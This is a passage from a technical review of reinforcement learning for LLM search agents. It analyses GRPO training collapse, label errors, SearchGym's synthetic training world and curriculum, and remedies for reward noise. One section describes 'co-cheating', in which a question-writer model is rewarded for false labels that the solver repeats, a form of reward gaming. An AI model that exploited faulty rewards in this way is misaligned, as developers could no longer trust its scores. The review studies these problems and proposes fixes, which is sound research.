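Zhang and colleagues illustrate the collapse with two training curves of average reward per rollout. In the Search-R1 run, which they took from that project's public logs, the reward swings widely and then collapses after about 160 steps. In the first stage of SearchGym training, it rises steadily. They attribute the difference to data quality.

But the data were far from the only difference between the two setups:

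| | Search-R1 | SearchGym, first stage |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Natural Questions and HotpotQA | Generated questions about an invented world |
| Documents | 2018 Wikipedia | About 3,600 generated pages |
| Reward | Exact match | F1 |
| Actions | Search only, at most 4 | Search and open pages, at most 16 turns |
| Results per search | 3 | 5 |

The curves measure different rewards, since one averages exact match and the other F1. The caption also leaves out whether the Search-R1 run used PPO or GRPO, and GRPO seems much more prone to collapse.

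Zhang and colleagues' ablations remove one part of the method at a time, but they do not isolate the effect of the data. The team could have done that by training its own system on Search-R1's questions or by falsifying some of SearchGym's labels. The SearchGym run may also have been stable because every question had evidence that the agent could find. An agent that succeeds more often receives fewer penalties, which would help keep training stable even if false labels had nothing to do with the collapse.

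### How penalties can erode correct answers

Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, give an explanation that doesn't involve the labels. Training should make correct rollouts more probable. They found that under GRPO, the probability of correct rollouts soon stops rising and later falls, even while the reward is still going up. They call this lazy likelihood displacement. It occurs when a correct rollout y satisfies

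ln π_new(y) − ln π_old(y) ≤ ε,

where π_old and π_new are the policies before and after training, and ε is a small or non-positive constant. Their explanation of the collapse has five steps:

1. Correct and incorrect rollouts for the same question often begin with the same search.
2. GRPO gives every word in a rollout the same advantage, so it penalises a good search if the final answer is wrong.
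3. The same network produces all the rollouts, so these penalties also make similar correct rollouts less probable.
4. The model becomes less confident, and penalties for improbable words change the network more.
5. The gradients grow until the updates wreck the policy.

The probability of a good search can stop rising because of how GRPO calculates advantages. Suppose that five attempts begin with the same query and one of them finds the right answer. The query gets an advantage of +2 from the successful attempt and −0.5 from each of the other four, which adds up to zero. The advantages in a group always sum to zero, however many attempts succeed. So if every attempt shares a query, GRPO neither raises nor lowers that query's probability overall, apart from effects such as differences in length.

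The probability falls only if the penalties outweigh the rewards. Deng and colleagues prove that this can happen when incorrect rollouts are improbable and the network represents them similarly to correct ones. An update changes a word's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the word's probability, so penalising a word with probability 0.01 has about ten times the effect of penalising one with probability 0.9. In their training runs, incorrect rollouts were consistently less probable than correct ones after about step 80.

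In the run described in most detail, on Natural Questions, the probability of correct rollouts was flat at first and declined slowly from about step 60 to step 120, while the reward kept rising and the gradients looked normal. After step 120 the probability dropped sharply, the reward began to fall, and finally the gradients exploded. By step 140, the first search in about 60% of incorrect rollouts retrieved the same documents as in a correct one.

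Deng and colleagues also measured the effect of single updates. They took the first 50 training questions, made eight attempts at each with a 3-billion-parameter model, and dropped the questions on which all attempts were right or all were wrong. For each remaining question, they made one GRPO update, measured how the probability of the correct attempts changed, and reset the model. Between steps 120 and 140, the update made the correct attempts less probable on more than half of the questions.

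The model's writing broke down too. In one failed attempt to name the main character of *Green Eggs and Ham*, the model wrote a long run of nonsense, including "clogging dull loose without double together", before it searched. Response length and the number of valid searches hardly changed before the collapse, so longer rollouts can't explain it.

### Stopping the collapse without changing the data

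A falling probability could be a symptom of the collapse instead of its cause, so Deng and colleagues intervened on it. They added a penalty to GRPO that applies to rollouts with an advantage of zero or more. If one of the agent's actions, such as a search with the reasoning before it, has become less probable overall, the penalty is

λ × Σ max(0, ln π_old(w) − ln π_new(w)),

where the sum runs over the words w in that action. The full formula also averages over all the words in these rollouts. Only words that lost probability add to the sum.

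The questions, labels, documents and exact-match reward were the same as Search-R1's, but the agents could take three turns instead of four. All four models collapsed within 300 steps with plain GRPO, and none collapsed with the penalty. The penalty's strength also mattered. A 3-billion-parameter model collapsed at about step 200 without the penalty and at about step 220 with λ = 0.01. With λ = 0.2 it was still stable at step 500, where the published curve ends.

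The penalty also went with higher average scores on seven question-answering benchmarks:

| Qwen2.5 model | Published GRPO score | Score with the penalty | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B base | 0.312 | 0.440 | 41% |
| 3B instruct | 0.336 | 0.441 | 31% |
| 7B base | 0.350 | 0.480 | 37% |
| 7B instruct | 0.396 | 0.483 | 22% |

Deng and colleagues report a gain of 45.2% for the first model, but the gain calculated from their scores is 41%. Stability alone accounts for less than half of that gain. The standard penalty raised the score only to 0.360, and the model still searched just once per question. A variant that penalised changes to the final answer less strongly led the model to search more than twice per question and raised the score to 0.440. The comparison scores were published for Search-R1 before its runs collapsed, so differences in setup may also explain some of the gains.

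The evidence about collapse is stronger, because Deng and colleagues ran both versions themselves. The agents trained stably on the uncorrected data, which contradicts the claim that stable training requires accurate rewards. It also shows that the errors in these data don't cause a collapse under every algorithm. But these runs don't rule out that false labels contributed to collapse, because the penalty might suppress damage from those labels along with other damage.

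### Updates that vanish

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Search Agent with One Line of Code*, used the same questions and documents but traced the collapse to drift between the old and new policies. Training software usually makes several small updates from one batch of rollouts, so the policy moves away from the version that wrote them. GRPO corrects for this by multiplying each word's update by the ratio

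r = π_new(w) / π_old(w).

If a word in a correct rollout has fallen to a tenth of its earlier probability, the ratio r is 0.1, and GRPO's update to raise that probability is only a tenth of its usual size. In Li and colleagues' plain GRPO run, the ratios stayed near 1 at first, then fell towards zero, and the reward fell too.

Li and colleagues describe gradients that vanish, while Deng and colleagues describe gradients that explode. Both can happen in the same run because GRPO's clipping limits only how far a rewarded word's probability can rise and how far a penalised word's can fall. If a rewarded word has become much less probable, the gradient that would restore it is tiny. If a penalised word has become much more probable, the gradient that would suppress it grows without limit as r, the ratio of the word's new probability to its old one, increases.

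Li and colleagues' remedy, Search Agent Policy Optimization (SAPO), adds γ log r to GRPO's objective for any word with a positive advantage whose ratio r is below a threshold. The push from this term doesn't shrink as r falls. They set γ to 0.1 and the threshold to 1. With that threshold, the term is the same function as Deng and colleagues' penalty, applied word by word without the check on the whole action. The two remedies are nearly the same, so their success can't show which explanation is better.

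SAPO's average score was 0.442, 10.6 points above the published score for Search-R1. When both methods used the same F1 reward and ran for 300 steps, SAPO raised the score from 0.388 to 0.429, a gain of 4.1 points. More than half of the 10.6-point gain therefore probably comes from other differences in setup. Deng and colleagues compared their agents with the same published scores, so their gains may also be inflated.

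Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of older rollouts more directly by increasing the batch from 32 to 512 while keeping each small update at 16 questions. Later updates therefore relied on rollouts from a more outdated policy. Qwen3-8B generally got worse as the batch grew, but Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct showed no consistent decline, so the harm from drift evidently depends on the model.

### Good searches that GRPO penalises

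*Negative Advantage Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often GRPO penalises a good search. It counts a penalised search as probably correct if every document the search retrieved also appeared in a correct rollout for the same question. By this measure, 43.97% of the searches that GRPO penalised in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model were probably correct. The measure seems fairly reliable, since people judged 89 out of 100 such searches helpful.

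Wu and colleagues also found that negative advantages outweighed positive ones during almost all of training. Advantages sum to zero across the rollouts in a group, so the imbalance presumably arises because failed rollouts are longer. They argue that these penalties push the model away from normal language and that the rewards are too weak to counteract this. Before a collapse, the model began to produce garbled text, and later it repeated the same words over and over.

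Their method, CalibAdv, makes three changes:

- It reduces the penalty on a search in proportion to the share of its documents that correct rollouts also retrieved.
- It scales up the positive advantages on final answers until they balance the negative ones.
- It puts the marker that opens the model's reasoning into the prompt, so training no longer rewards or penalises that marker.

Wu and colleagues compared the methods on questions from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, using the same 2018 copy of Wikipedia. They counted a run as collapsed if the reward nearly reached its peak and then stayed below 80% of that peak for five steps in a row.

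| Model | Plain GRPO | Deng and colleagues' penalty | CalibAdv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Collapsed at step 58 of 205 | No collapse | No collapse |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Collapsed at step 292 of 410 | No usable model | No collapse |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Collapsed at step 40 of 205 | No collapse | No collapse |

This confirms that Deng and colleagues' penalty can prevent a collapse, but it failed on the smaller Qwen model, where training made no progress. Wu and colleagues think the penalty restricted exploration too much. Deng and colleagues did not have this problem with models of the same size, so the result may depend on the training settings.

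Wu and colleagues kept the 7-billion-parameter model from collapsing, and raised its average F1 score, without changing any labels. Moving the opening marker into the prompt was enough for the model to complete a full pass through the data, and the score rose from 49.15 to 52.63, although the model still wrote near-nonsense in about 7% of its answers. Reducing the penalties on good searches raised the score to 56.25, and balancing the advantages on final answers raised it to 56.70 and eliminated the nonsense.

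In a separate test, Wu and colleagues varied only the balance between positive and negative advantages. Training collapsed when positive advantages were given less weight, and remained stable but reached a lower final reward when they were given more. This test is better evidence that the balance matters than the observation that negative advantages dominate before a collapse.

### Collapse without any labels

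All of these search experiments used data with some wrong labels, so they can't show whether plain GRPO would have collapsed on perfect data. Games can help answer that question because the program that runs the game calculates the reward. In *RAGEN* (2025), Wang, Wang and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters on three games: Bandit, a choice between two options with random payoffs; Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle; and Frozen Lake, a walk across a slippery grid.

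Training improved the model at first and then often collapsed. In Bandit, the model's reasoning was varied early on but later settled into fixed phrases, which Wang and colleagues call an echo trap. Sokoban is the most informative case because its rules involve no chance, so bad luck couldn't make a good move look bad. Training still collapsed there with both PPO and GRPO, which shows that a collapse doesn't require a wrong reward. However, the model was tiny, and its collapse may not have had the same cause as those of search agents.

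A drop in the spread of rewards often preceded collapse. In Frozen Lake with PPO, the spread dropped at about step 40, and the average reward collapsed at about step 90. A possible remedy was therefore to train only on the starting positions where the model's results varied most. In Frozen Lake, keeping the most varied 75% delayed the collapse from about step 100 to step 140, and keeping 50% prevented it.

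A follow-up, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, examines a failure that is harder to notice. A model's reasoning can remain varied but stop depending on the question. If X is the input and Z the reasoning, the total variety of the reasoning is

H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X).

H(Z | X) measures how much the reasoning varies for the same input, and I(X; Z) measures how much it depends on the input. Developers usually monitor only H(Z | X). To estimate I(X; Z), the researchers check which input in a batch makes a piece of reasoning most probable. If that is the true input no more often than chance would predict, the model is using a template, a failure they call template collapse.

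The proposed cause is a weak reward signal. When all attempts at a task earn similar rewards, the reward contributes little to the update. The penalty for moving away from the starting model and the bonus for varied output stay just as strong, and neither depends on solving the task. Selecting tasks with a large spread of rewards raised the average peak success rate on four tasks from 67.6% to 74.5% with PPO, and from 67.5% to 71.2% with GRPO.

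The method stops helping when the variation in rewards is mostly noise. In Frozen Lake, its advantage disappeared once the researchers raised the game's randomness to 80% or more. A false label could cause a similar problem. If the model answers "Kwaheri" in one of eight attempts and that matches the false label, the rewards vary, so the method may well keep a question that trains the model to give the wrong answer.

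### PPO under the same rewards

Deng and colleagues note that PPO is comparatively stable in the setting where GRPO collapses, although both algorithms use the same labels. If false labels were the main cause of the collapse, PPO should be at least as vulnerable, since it can learn even from questions on which every attempt scores zero.

In the SearchGym paper's own results, the Search-R1 agent built on the 7-billion-parameter base model averages 52.63 with PPO and 39.70 with GRPO. SearchGym's agent, built on the same model, averages 58.56. Switching from GRPO to PPO therefore closes more than two-thirds of the gap between the Search-R1 GRPO agent and SearchGym's, without correcting any labels.

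That example isn't typical, though. With the instruction-tuned version of the model, PPO averages 39.67 and GRPO 42.87. The exact-match scores published for Search-R1 show the same mixed picture:

| Qwen2.5 model | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 3B base | 0.303 | 0.312 |
| 3B instruct | 0.325 | 0.336 |
| 7B base | 0.431 | 0.350 |
| 7B instruct | 0.385 | 0.396 |

PPO scores far higher than GRPO for one model and about a point lower for the other three. The GRPO scores come from before the collapse, so they don't reflect the instability. PPO seems to make training more stable without reliably producing a better agent.

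Nobody has fully explained why PPO is more stable. In *RAGEN*, Wang and colleagues suggest that its extra network, which predicts the reward, smooths the updates. PPO collapsed later than GRPO in Bandit and Sokoban, but GRPO was more stable in Frozen Lake, where chance makes the reward hard to predict. PPO also penalises good searches in failed rollouts, so it should be open to some of the same damage and may only delay a collapse.

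### Could label errors speed up the collapse?

False labels and faulty updates could also act together. A false negative penalises a correct rollout, which may closely resemble the rewarded rollouts. According to Deng and colleagues' theory, that resemblance is one of the conditions under which penalties do the most damage.

One of their own examples fits this idea. The question asked who won the 2015 grand final of the NRL, Australia's rugby league competition, and the label was "North Queensland Cowboys". Two attempts made nearly the same search. One gave the full name and earned the reward, while the other answered "North Queensland" and earned nothing. Deng and colleagues call the second answer incorrect, but most people would accept it, and one of the retrieved passages refers to the team as "North Queensland".

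Suppose that three of five nearly identical attempts give the full name and two give the short one. Exact match gives the first three an advantage of +0.82 and the other two −1.22. A checker that accepted both names would reward all five, and GRPO would make no update. F1 would give the short name 0.8 instead of zero, but the advantages would be exactly the same after dividing by the standard deviation.

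This was one of the two questions on which the update at step 140 did the most damage to correct rollouts. The other was the *Green Eggs and Ham* question, where the checker rejected "The first-person narrator" and the label was "Sam-I-am". The rejected answer is also defensible, since the book's unnamed narrator is as much a main character as Sam. But two examples picked for their severity can't show that checker errors usually make the problem worse.

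Label errors could also contribute by producing groups in which every attempt scores zero. Such a group has no effect under plain GRPO, but if training includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, that penalty still applies. *RAGEN-2* suggests that many such updates could weaken the link between the question and the reasoning. The effect is probably small in Search-R1-style training, where Deng and colleagues used a penalty weight of only 0.001. Hard questions with correct labels also produce all-zero groups.

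The timing is evidence against a large role for repeated false labels. Deng and colleagues used batches of 512, so 300 steps cover at most 153,600 questions. Li and colleagues count 169,615 questions in the combined training set. All four plain GRPO runs therefore collapsed during the first pass through the data, before any false label could reward the same wrong answer again. Errors that reward the same habit across different questions could still have done harm within that pass.

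Ordinary GRPO also penalises many good searches even when the labels are correct. Wu and colleagues estimated that 44% of penalised searches were good, whereas the SearchGym audit flagged only 2.82% of items for factual errors. These percentages measure different things, but they suggest that false labels add little to the problem. Checkers that reject correct answers because of their wording could add more.

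The hypothesis that label errors speed up the collapse has not been tested. To test it, researchers could train agents with plain GRPO on the same questions and documents under three versions of the reward: the original, one that accepts the correct answers the original wrongly rejects, and one that rejects an additional share of correct answers at random. If the hypothesis is right, the collapse should come later with the second version than with the original, and earlier with the third, on average over several runs.

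## Training in a clean simulated world with a curriculum

To avoid corrupted rewards, Zhang and colleagues trained the SearchGym agents in a small invented world where questions, answers and documents should all agree, giving them easy questions before hard ones. The agents then did well on real benchmarks. But when the researchers removed the easy-to-hard order and kept the invented world, the average score on seven question-answering sets fell from 58.6 to about 52.9. A Search-R1 agent trained with PPO on uncorrected data scored 52.6. Clean rewards alone were therefore not enough to clearly beat the better agents trained on real data.

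### Building the world

The world begins as a knowledge graph, a network whose nodes are entities such as people, cities, companies and universities, and whose links are facts connecting them. A set of rules determines which facts each kind of entity can have. For example, a person has one spouse and a city lies in one country, but a country can contain many cities. A program fills the graph with invented names and numbers.

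The language model DeepSeek-V3.2 then writes a Wikipedia-style page for each entity. It must include the entity's facts and may add background detail, but no new names, dates, numbers or relationships. This produces about 3,600 pages, each with its own web address. An agent can search, which returns short excerpts from five pages, or open a page and read it in full.

A fact can be in the corpus and still be hard to find, so Zhang and colleagues test every link. For a link from entity u to entity v, they generate 15 search queries and keep the link only if

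(number of queries that return v's page among the top results) ≥ 5.

This should prevent the problem of missing evidence that Zhao and colleagues found with the 2018 copy of Wikipedia, but it doesn't ensure that an agent will find the evidence in time. An agent has at most 16 turns in training. If its own queries worked only a third of the time, the minimum that the test allows, a chain of six links would take 18 searches on average. Most links are probably easier to find than that.

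Finally, the program samples paths through the remaining graph, and DeepSeek-V3.2 turns them into questions of three types:

| Type | What the agent has to do | Links | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Follow one chain of facts | 1 to 6 | 31,648 |
| Parallel | Follow two separate chains and compare or combine the results | up to 12 | 6,802 |
| Nested | Use the answer to one chain as the start of another | 7 to 12 | 2,622 |

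A parallel question might describe two people, each only through a chain of facts, and ask which is older. Zhang and colleagues set aside 642 questions for testing. Generating all the pages and questions cost $50, whereas they estimate that one training run with a live search engine costs more than $500 in search fees.

### From a path to a reward

One of the test questions is about an invented person, Gholir Hayami. Its path through the graph is

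Gholir Hayami → Riverside → Ythrel → Fhalth,

which leads from the person to the city of birth, then to the city's country and that country's official language. The question names only Hayami and asks for the language. An agent trained in SearchGym looked up each link in turn and answered "Fhalth". A version of ASearcher, a rival search agent, stopped early and guessed "English". The commercial model Kimi K2 made up a "Republic of Valeria".

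During training, the reward for such a question is the F1 score between the answer and the label, so "Fhalth" scores 1 and "English" scores 0. If three of eight attempts answer "Fhalth" and the others guess "English", GRPO gives the successful attempts an advantage of +1.29 and the others −0.77. The update favours the attempts that kept searching. It can't favour a guess from memory, because no model could have learned about Fhalth before training in this world.

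With real questions, an agent may answer from memory instead of relying on its search results. *DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026) tested 12 search agents on questions from HotpotQA and replaced every search result with a document containing false facts. Every agent still answered at least 10% of the questions correctly, presumably from memory, and one based on GPT-5-mini answered 60% correctly. Under the same conditions, the agents scored almost zero on a newer set of questions that models are unlikely to have seen.

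SearchGym's world is invented, so the model can't know its facts before training, but it could memorise some of them during training. There are about 41,000 questions on 3,600 pages, and training can go through them five times. The 642 test questions are about the same pages, so scores on them can't show whether the policy memorised facts. The results on real questions are better evidence that the agents learned to search.

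### Errors that the pipeline can still make

Zhang and colleagues write that every SearchGym question can provide a correct reward. The labels can't go out of date, which removes the largest category in their audit of Search-R1's data. But they report no audit of their own questions, and the prompts they used to generate them contain mistakes.

The general prompt for simple questions includes this path as an example:

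126 research awards → Seeker University → Zorvan → Xandor.

Xandor is the sister city of Zorvan, and the label is "Xandor". The prompt gives an example of an excellent question for this path: "In which city is the university that has 126 research awards located?" This question leaves out the last link, so its answer is Zorvan, and an agent that answered correctly would receive no reward. A more specialised prompt for short chains contains a corrected version, so it is unclear how many questions in the finished data have this fault.

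Other questions may have several correct answers. The same prompt recommends the question "In which city are there 7 universities?", with the label "Zarnok", but other cities in the graph might also have seven. The retrieval test can't detect this because it checks only that a search can find Zarnok. Nested questions have a similar risk when they identify a company only by its founding year.

F1 still gives partial credit for wrong answers. In another example from the prompts, a path runs from Silverwind City to Silverwind Country. An agent that stopped one link early and answered "Silverwind City" would get half the full reward.

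These errors may be rare, but writing sound questions automatically is hard. In *REDSearcher*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had people inspect 500 generated questions that had passed several automatic filters but not yet the final round of checks, and only a little over 85% were sound. Those questions were more complicated than SearchGym's and used real documents, so SearchGym's error rate could be much lower. But without a similar check, nobody knows whether it is lower than the rate in Search-R1's training data.

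### Easy questions first

The curriculum has two stages. In the first, agents train only on simple questions with 1 to 6 links. Once they are reasonably good at these, the second stage adds parallel and nested questions and increases the share of problems with 6 to 12 links.

The reason for this order has nothing to do with wrong labels. On a long problem, an untrained agent may fail at every attempt, which leaves GRPO nothing to learn from. Suppose an agent follows each link correctly 60% of the time. It then completes a chain of 12 links in only 0.2% of attempts, and a group of eight attempts contains a success less than 2% of the time. If practice on short chains raises its success rate per link to 90%, it completes the long chain in 28% of attempts, and 93% of groups contain a success. (Partial credit from F1 makes all-zero groups somewhat less common than this suggests.)

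After the curriculum, the agents train for 200 more steps on questions from ordinary benchmarks, using the 2018 copy of Wikipedia, to get used to real pages. Zhang and colleagues describe this phase in an appendix and call it minimal. But each step uses 128 questions, so the phase covers up to 25,600, more than half the number in the whole synthetic set.

This phase complicates the argument. The finished agents learned partly from the kind of data that Zhang and colleagues blame for corrupted rewards, apparently without harm. The phase may also explain some of the agents' success on real benchmarks, since it trained them on similar questions and documents. The paper doesn't include an agent that skipped the simulated world and trained only for these 200 steps, so it's unclear how much the phase contributed.

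### Results on real questions

Zhang and colleagues tested the agents on seven question-answering sets, three that usually need one search and four that need several. They also used two sets of harder research tasks, GAIA and xbench-DeepSearch, where the agents searched the live web and a question counted as solved if any of four attempts was right. A language model judged all the answers. The table shows results for agents built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model; the trained agents all started from its base version.

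| Agent | Seven question sets | GAIA | xbench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 18.09 | – | – |
| One search, no further training | 27.51 | – | – |
| Search-R1 with GRPO | 39.70 | – | – |
| ZeroSearch | 39.87 | – | – |
| Search-R1 with PPO | 52.63 | – | – |
| ASearcher, trained on the live web | 54.64 | 38.83 | 32.00 |
| ASearcher, trained on local documents | 56.61 | 26.21 | 43.00 |
| SearchGym | 58.56 | 42.72 | 49.00 |

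ZeroSearch also trains in a simulation, where a language model generates the search results. Its low score suggests that simulation alone doesn't explain why SearchGym works.

The paper's headline result is a 10.6% relative improvement across all nine sets over the version of ASearcher trained on the live web. Over the version trained on local documents, the relative improvement is 7.8% across the nine sets and 3.4% (just under 2 points) on the seven question-answering sets. The locally trained version is the more informative comparison because it learned from real-world questions without a live search engine. It should have done much worse if successful training required accurate rewards of SearchGym's kind.

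The differences on the harder sets are larger but less certain. The GAIA set used here has only 103 questions, so SearchGym's lead over the web-trained ASearcher amounts to four questions. The two versions of ASearcher also rank in opposite orders on GAIA and xbench, which suggests that scores on such small sets depend a good deal on chance.

Results for other models are mixed. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model reached 54.96 on the seven sets with SearchGym's training, compared with 30.48 with Search-R1's. But the instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model reached only 46.51 with SearchGym's training, 12 points below the base version, so clean feedback doesn't guarantee a good agent. Untrained versions of the newer Qwen3 models, given a single search, beat the SearchGym agent on two of the three sets of simpler questions, so the benefit is mainly on questions that take several searches.

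SearchGym's agent also searched less than the web-trained ASearcher on the harder tasks, with 3.71 searches per question instead of 5.92. Zhang and colleagues present this as better efficiency, but SearchGym's agent opened many more pages and produced 61% more text, so it mostly saves search fees.

### What the curriculum ablation measures

To find out which parts of the method mattered, Zhang and colleagues removed them one at a time:

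| Training | Simpler sets | Multi-step sets | GAIA | xbench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 56.63 | 60.00 | 42.72 | 49.00 | 52.09 |
| Same tasks in mixed order | 54.50 | 51.68 | 33.98 | 48.00 | 47.04 |
| First stage only | 54.37 | 52.86 | 28.16 | 37.00 | 43.10 |
| No separate action for opening pages | 54.63 | 52.33 | 35.92 | 45.00 | 46.97 |

The curriculum improved the average by 5 points over mixed training. The best evidence for it is the 8.3-point gain on the multi-step sets, which contain 3,125 questions. The gain on GAIA is about the same size but comes from nine questions, and the gain on xbench is one point. Each row of results seems to come from one training run.

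Long problems in the second stage also helped. Raising the maximum chain length from six links to nine made little difference on the harder tasks, but raising it to 12 improved performance on them substantially.

None of these comparisons measures the effect of clean rewards. The agent trained on mixed tasks got its feedback from the same environment as the agent trained in stages, so the 5-point difference comes from the order of the tasks. Mixed training didn't collapse, so the result doesn't support the paper's claim that a gradual increase in difficulty is essential for stability.

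The ablation does allow a rough comparison with agents trained on real data. Mixed training averages 52.9 on the seven question-answering sets when the first two columns are weighted by their number of sets. That is 13 points above Search-R1 with GRPO, almost equal to Search-R1 with PPO, and nearly 4 points below the locally trained ASearcher. The comparison is inconclusive because the agents differ in too many ways. Search-R1 can't open pages, and SearchGym's agents had the extra 200 steps. Removing the separate action for opening pages lowered the score of SearchGym's agent as much as removing the curriculum did, and that action has nothing to do with rewards either.

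The missing experiment is a run in the same world with deliberately wrong labels. SearchGym is unusually well suited to it because its program has a record of every fact. Researchers could change Gholir Hayami's birthplace on the relevant pages and keep the old label, which would imitate an outdated answer exactly. They could do this for 3% or 20% of the questions and keep everything else the same, including the order of the tasks. If accurate rewards are necessary for stable training, these runs should become unstable as the share of wrong labels grows. If the runs only end with somewhat lower scores, as most models did in the mathematics experiments, that claim is too strong.

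### Other simulated worlds

Later projects support training search agents in simulation, though they differ on how tidy the simulation should be. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-AgentWorld* describes a language model that acts as the search engine and invents a consistent fictional world from a short description. Agents trained this way scored 50.3%, compared with 45.6% for agents trained with a live search engine. As in SearchGym, the fiction stops agents from answering from memory. It also keeps them from mistaking simulated facts for real ones.

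This is a more direct comparison between simulation and live search than any in the SearchGym paper, but it doesn't isolate clean rewards. The advantage may come from harder practice, since the simulator can be instructed to hide an answer from the first results or return incomplete ones, which forces the agent to search more. A simulator that writes its results during training could also contradict itself, whereas SearchGym's pages are fixed before training starts. The Qwen Team found that the simulation became less faithful when its initial description lacked detail.

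In *ProMMSearchAgent*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared local and live search more closely, using agents that answer questions about images. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with the same questions and rewards. One searched a 2025 copy of Wikipedia during training and the other used Google. When both were tested on the live web, the agent trained on Wikipedia averaged 48.83% across five benchmarks, 1.88 points below the agent trained with Google. Local searches were 13 times faster and cost almost nothing.

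The local corpus in this experiment was far from clean in SearchGym's sense. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that it can't answer many of the harder questions. When they sent the trained agent's queries on 246 questions to both search engines, the agent answered 64.1% correctly with Google's results and 56.1% with the local ones. Yet training with the poorer local search engine lowered the agent's score by less than 2 points.

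The reward may be part of the explanation, because it doesn't depend only on the final answer. A fifth of it is for deciding correctly whether to search, so an agent can earn something for a sensible search that finds nothing. This part of the reward can be wrong, because the researchers marked a question as needing a search if the untrained model failed it eight times without one. In a check of 200 such questions, only 78.5% needed outside facts. Both agents trained with this reward, so the comparison can't show how much it helped.

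Chu and colleagues deliberately made their simulated world messy. It contains tens of millions of documents from Wikipedia and the web, including all the evidence needed to answer the questions. The evidence is spread across many pages and surrounded by irrelevant ones, so agents have to learn to tell relevant pages from irrelevant ones. Generated questions often had several valid answers or inconsistent labels, so to keep the labels clean, the researchers had another agent look up the evidence and reject faulty questions. According to a human check, this cut the error rate by a factor of ten.

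Reinforcement learning then raised their 30-billion-parameter agent's average on four difficult benchmarks from 47.4 to 51.3, while its tool calls per question fell from about 101 to 90. They didn't train an agent without the noise or without the label check, so it isn't clear what either contributed. But their design shows that an agent can encounter misleading documents and still receive an accurate score for its answer.

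Every page in SearchGym agrees with the graph, so its agents get no practice with misleading documents and have little reason to learn to doubt them. Rousseau and colleagues found weaknesses of this kind in other trained search agents. Search-R1 answered 78% to 80% of questions correctly however disreputable the sources looked, and showed no clear change in how often it abstained. The documents in that test contained correct facts, so trusting them did no harm. But when the researchers replaced all the documents with irrelevant ones, Search-R1 kept answering instead of abstaining, and its share of wrong answers rose from 19.5% to 79.2%.

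Search-R1 learned from real Wikipedia pages, so this weakness isn't limited to agents trained in simulated worlds. Rousseau and colleagues didn't test SearchGym's agents, which might do better or worse. An agent trained in a world where every question has an answer could learn to always give one, as with any reward that gives no credit for abstaining.

### When the question-writer learns too

SearchGym's program sets each label before any agent attempts the question, and the question-writer doesn't change during training. Some newer systems drop both safeguards. They train one model to write questions and answers from documents and another to solve them, and reward the question-writer according to how the solver does. The curriculum then adjusts to the solver's ability, but the two models can start to confirm each other's mistakes.

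Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *False Frontiers*, call this co-cheating. (They are a different group from the Chen and colleagues who studied random rewards.) They examined Dr. Zero, a system in which the solver attempts each new question five times. If k of the five answers match the question-writer's label, the question-writer earns

f(k) = (5 − k)/4 for k from 1 to 4, and 0 otherwise.

The formula favours questions that the solver can answer only occasionally, but it can also reward false labels. If exactly one attempt repeats a false label, the question-writer earns the maximum reward of 1, while a true label that four attempts match earns only 0.25. A false label that no attempt repeats earns nothing.

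The error can then reinforce itself without either model intending it. A false label trains the solver to give the wrong answer, the solver repeats it on a later question about the same document, and the match rewards the question-writer for producing more questions of that kind.

After training, Chen and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra work out the right answers from the source documents, then counted how often a solver's answer matched a wrong label. In the first of three training rounds, this happened in 0.4% of cases for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model and 0.3% for a 9-billion-parameter one. By the third round, the figures were 6.1% and 8.8%. About a quarter of the labels were wrong by then, a far higher share than anyone has found in Search-R1's data.

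For the larger model, the third-round figures imply that the labels accepted about 96% of the solver's correct answers and 28% of its wrong ones, which gives a J of roughly 0.68. In theory, random errors at this level would slow learning without causing collapse, and the system did keep improving, though only from 40.9% to 42.8% on seven benchmarks. But these errors weren't random and were becoming more common.

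Chen and colleagues tried two remedies. The first checks each label before training. The model answers the question three times with the source document and three times without it, and the question is kept only if the two majority answers agree. The second, CrossFit, divides the source documents into two groups and trains an extra solver on each. Questions from one group go to the solver trained on the other, and its answers determine the question-writer's reward. That solver has never learned from a label based on the same document, so it can't repeat an error it learned from one. The main solver still trains on all the questions.

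| Method | False agreement, 4B and 9B | Average on seven benchmarks, 4B and 9B | Extra computing budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 6.1%, 8.8% | 40.0%, 42.8% | – |
| Repeated answers | 5.7%, 7.2% | 40.7%, 43.6% | 90% |
| CrossFit | 3.0%, 3.7% | 48.8%, 51.2% | 72–79% |
| Both | 2.0%, 1.7% | 49.1%, 51.5% | 161–169% |

Repeated answers help little because all six come from the same model, which can make the same mistake each time. CrossFit works much better. A further test to find out why used 3,000 saved questions and varied only how the solver that judged them was trained. An extra solver trained on the same documents left false agreement at 6.4% and 8.7%. Dividing the questions at random reduced it only to 5.0% and 6.2%, because questions about the same document could still end up in both groups. Dividing them by document reduced it to 0.4% and 0.1%.

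That test shows convincingly that the solver's earlier training on the same documents causes most of the false agreement. The reason CrossFit improved the benchmark scores by more than 8 points is less clear, because it changed which questions the question-writer produced as well as making the labels more accurate, and the main results seem to come from one run per setting. CrossFit also can't remove errors that both solvers learned before this training began, or errors that appear in documents from both groups.

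## Repairing the reward without rebuilding the environment

A developer who wants to keep real questions and documents can try to repair the reward instead of building a new environment. The remedies adjust the training update for known error rates, recheck rejected answers, clean up the agent's attempts, or change the training set. Most raise scores by a few points when the errors are of the kind they were designed for. Gupta and Joshi found no remedy that handles random, systematic and exploitable errors together, and only relabelling corrects a false label.

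### Recovering the average reward

If a verifier's errors are random, an answer's average reward is FPR + J × r\*, where r\* is the intended reward and J is 1 − FPR − FNR. Subtracting FPR and dividing by J undoes the distortion. This is the backward correction:

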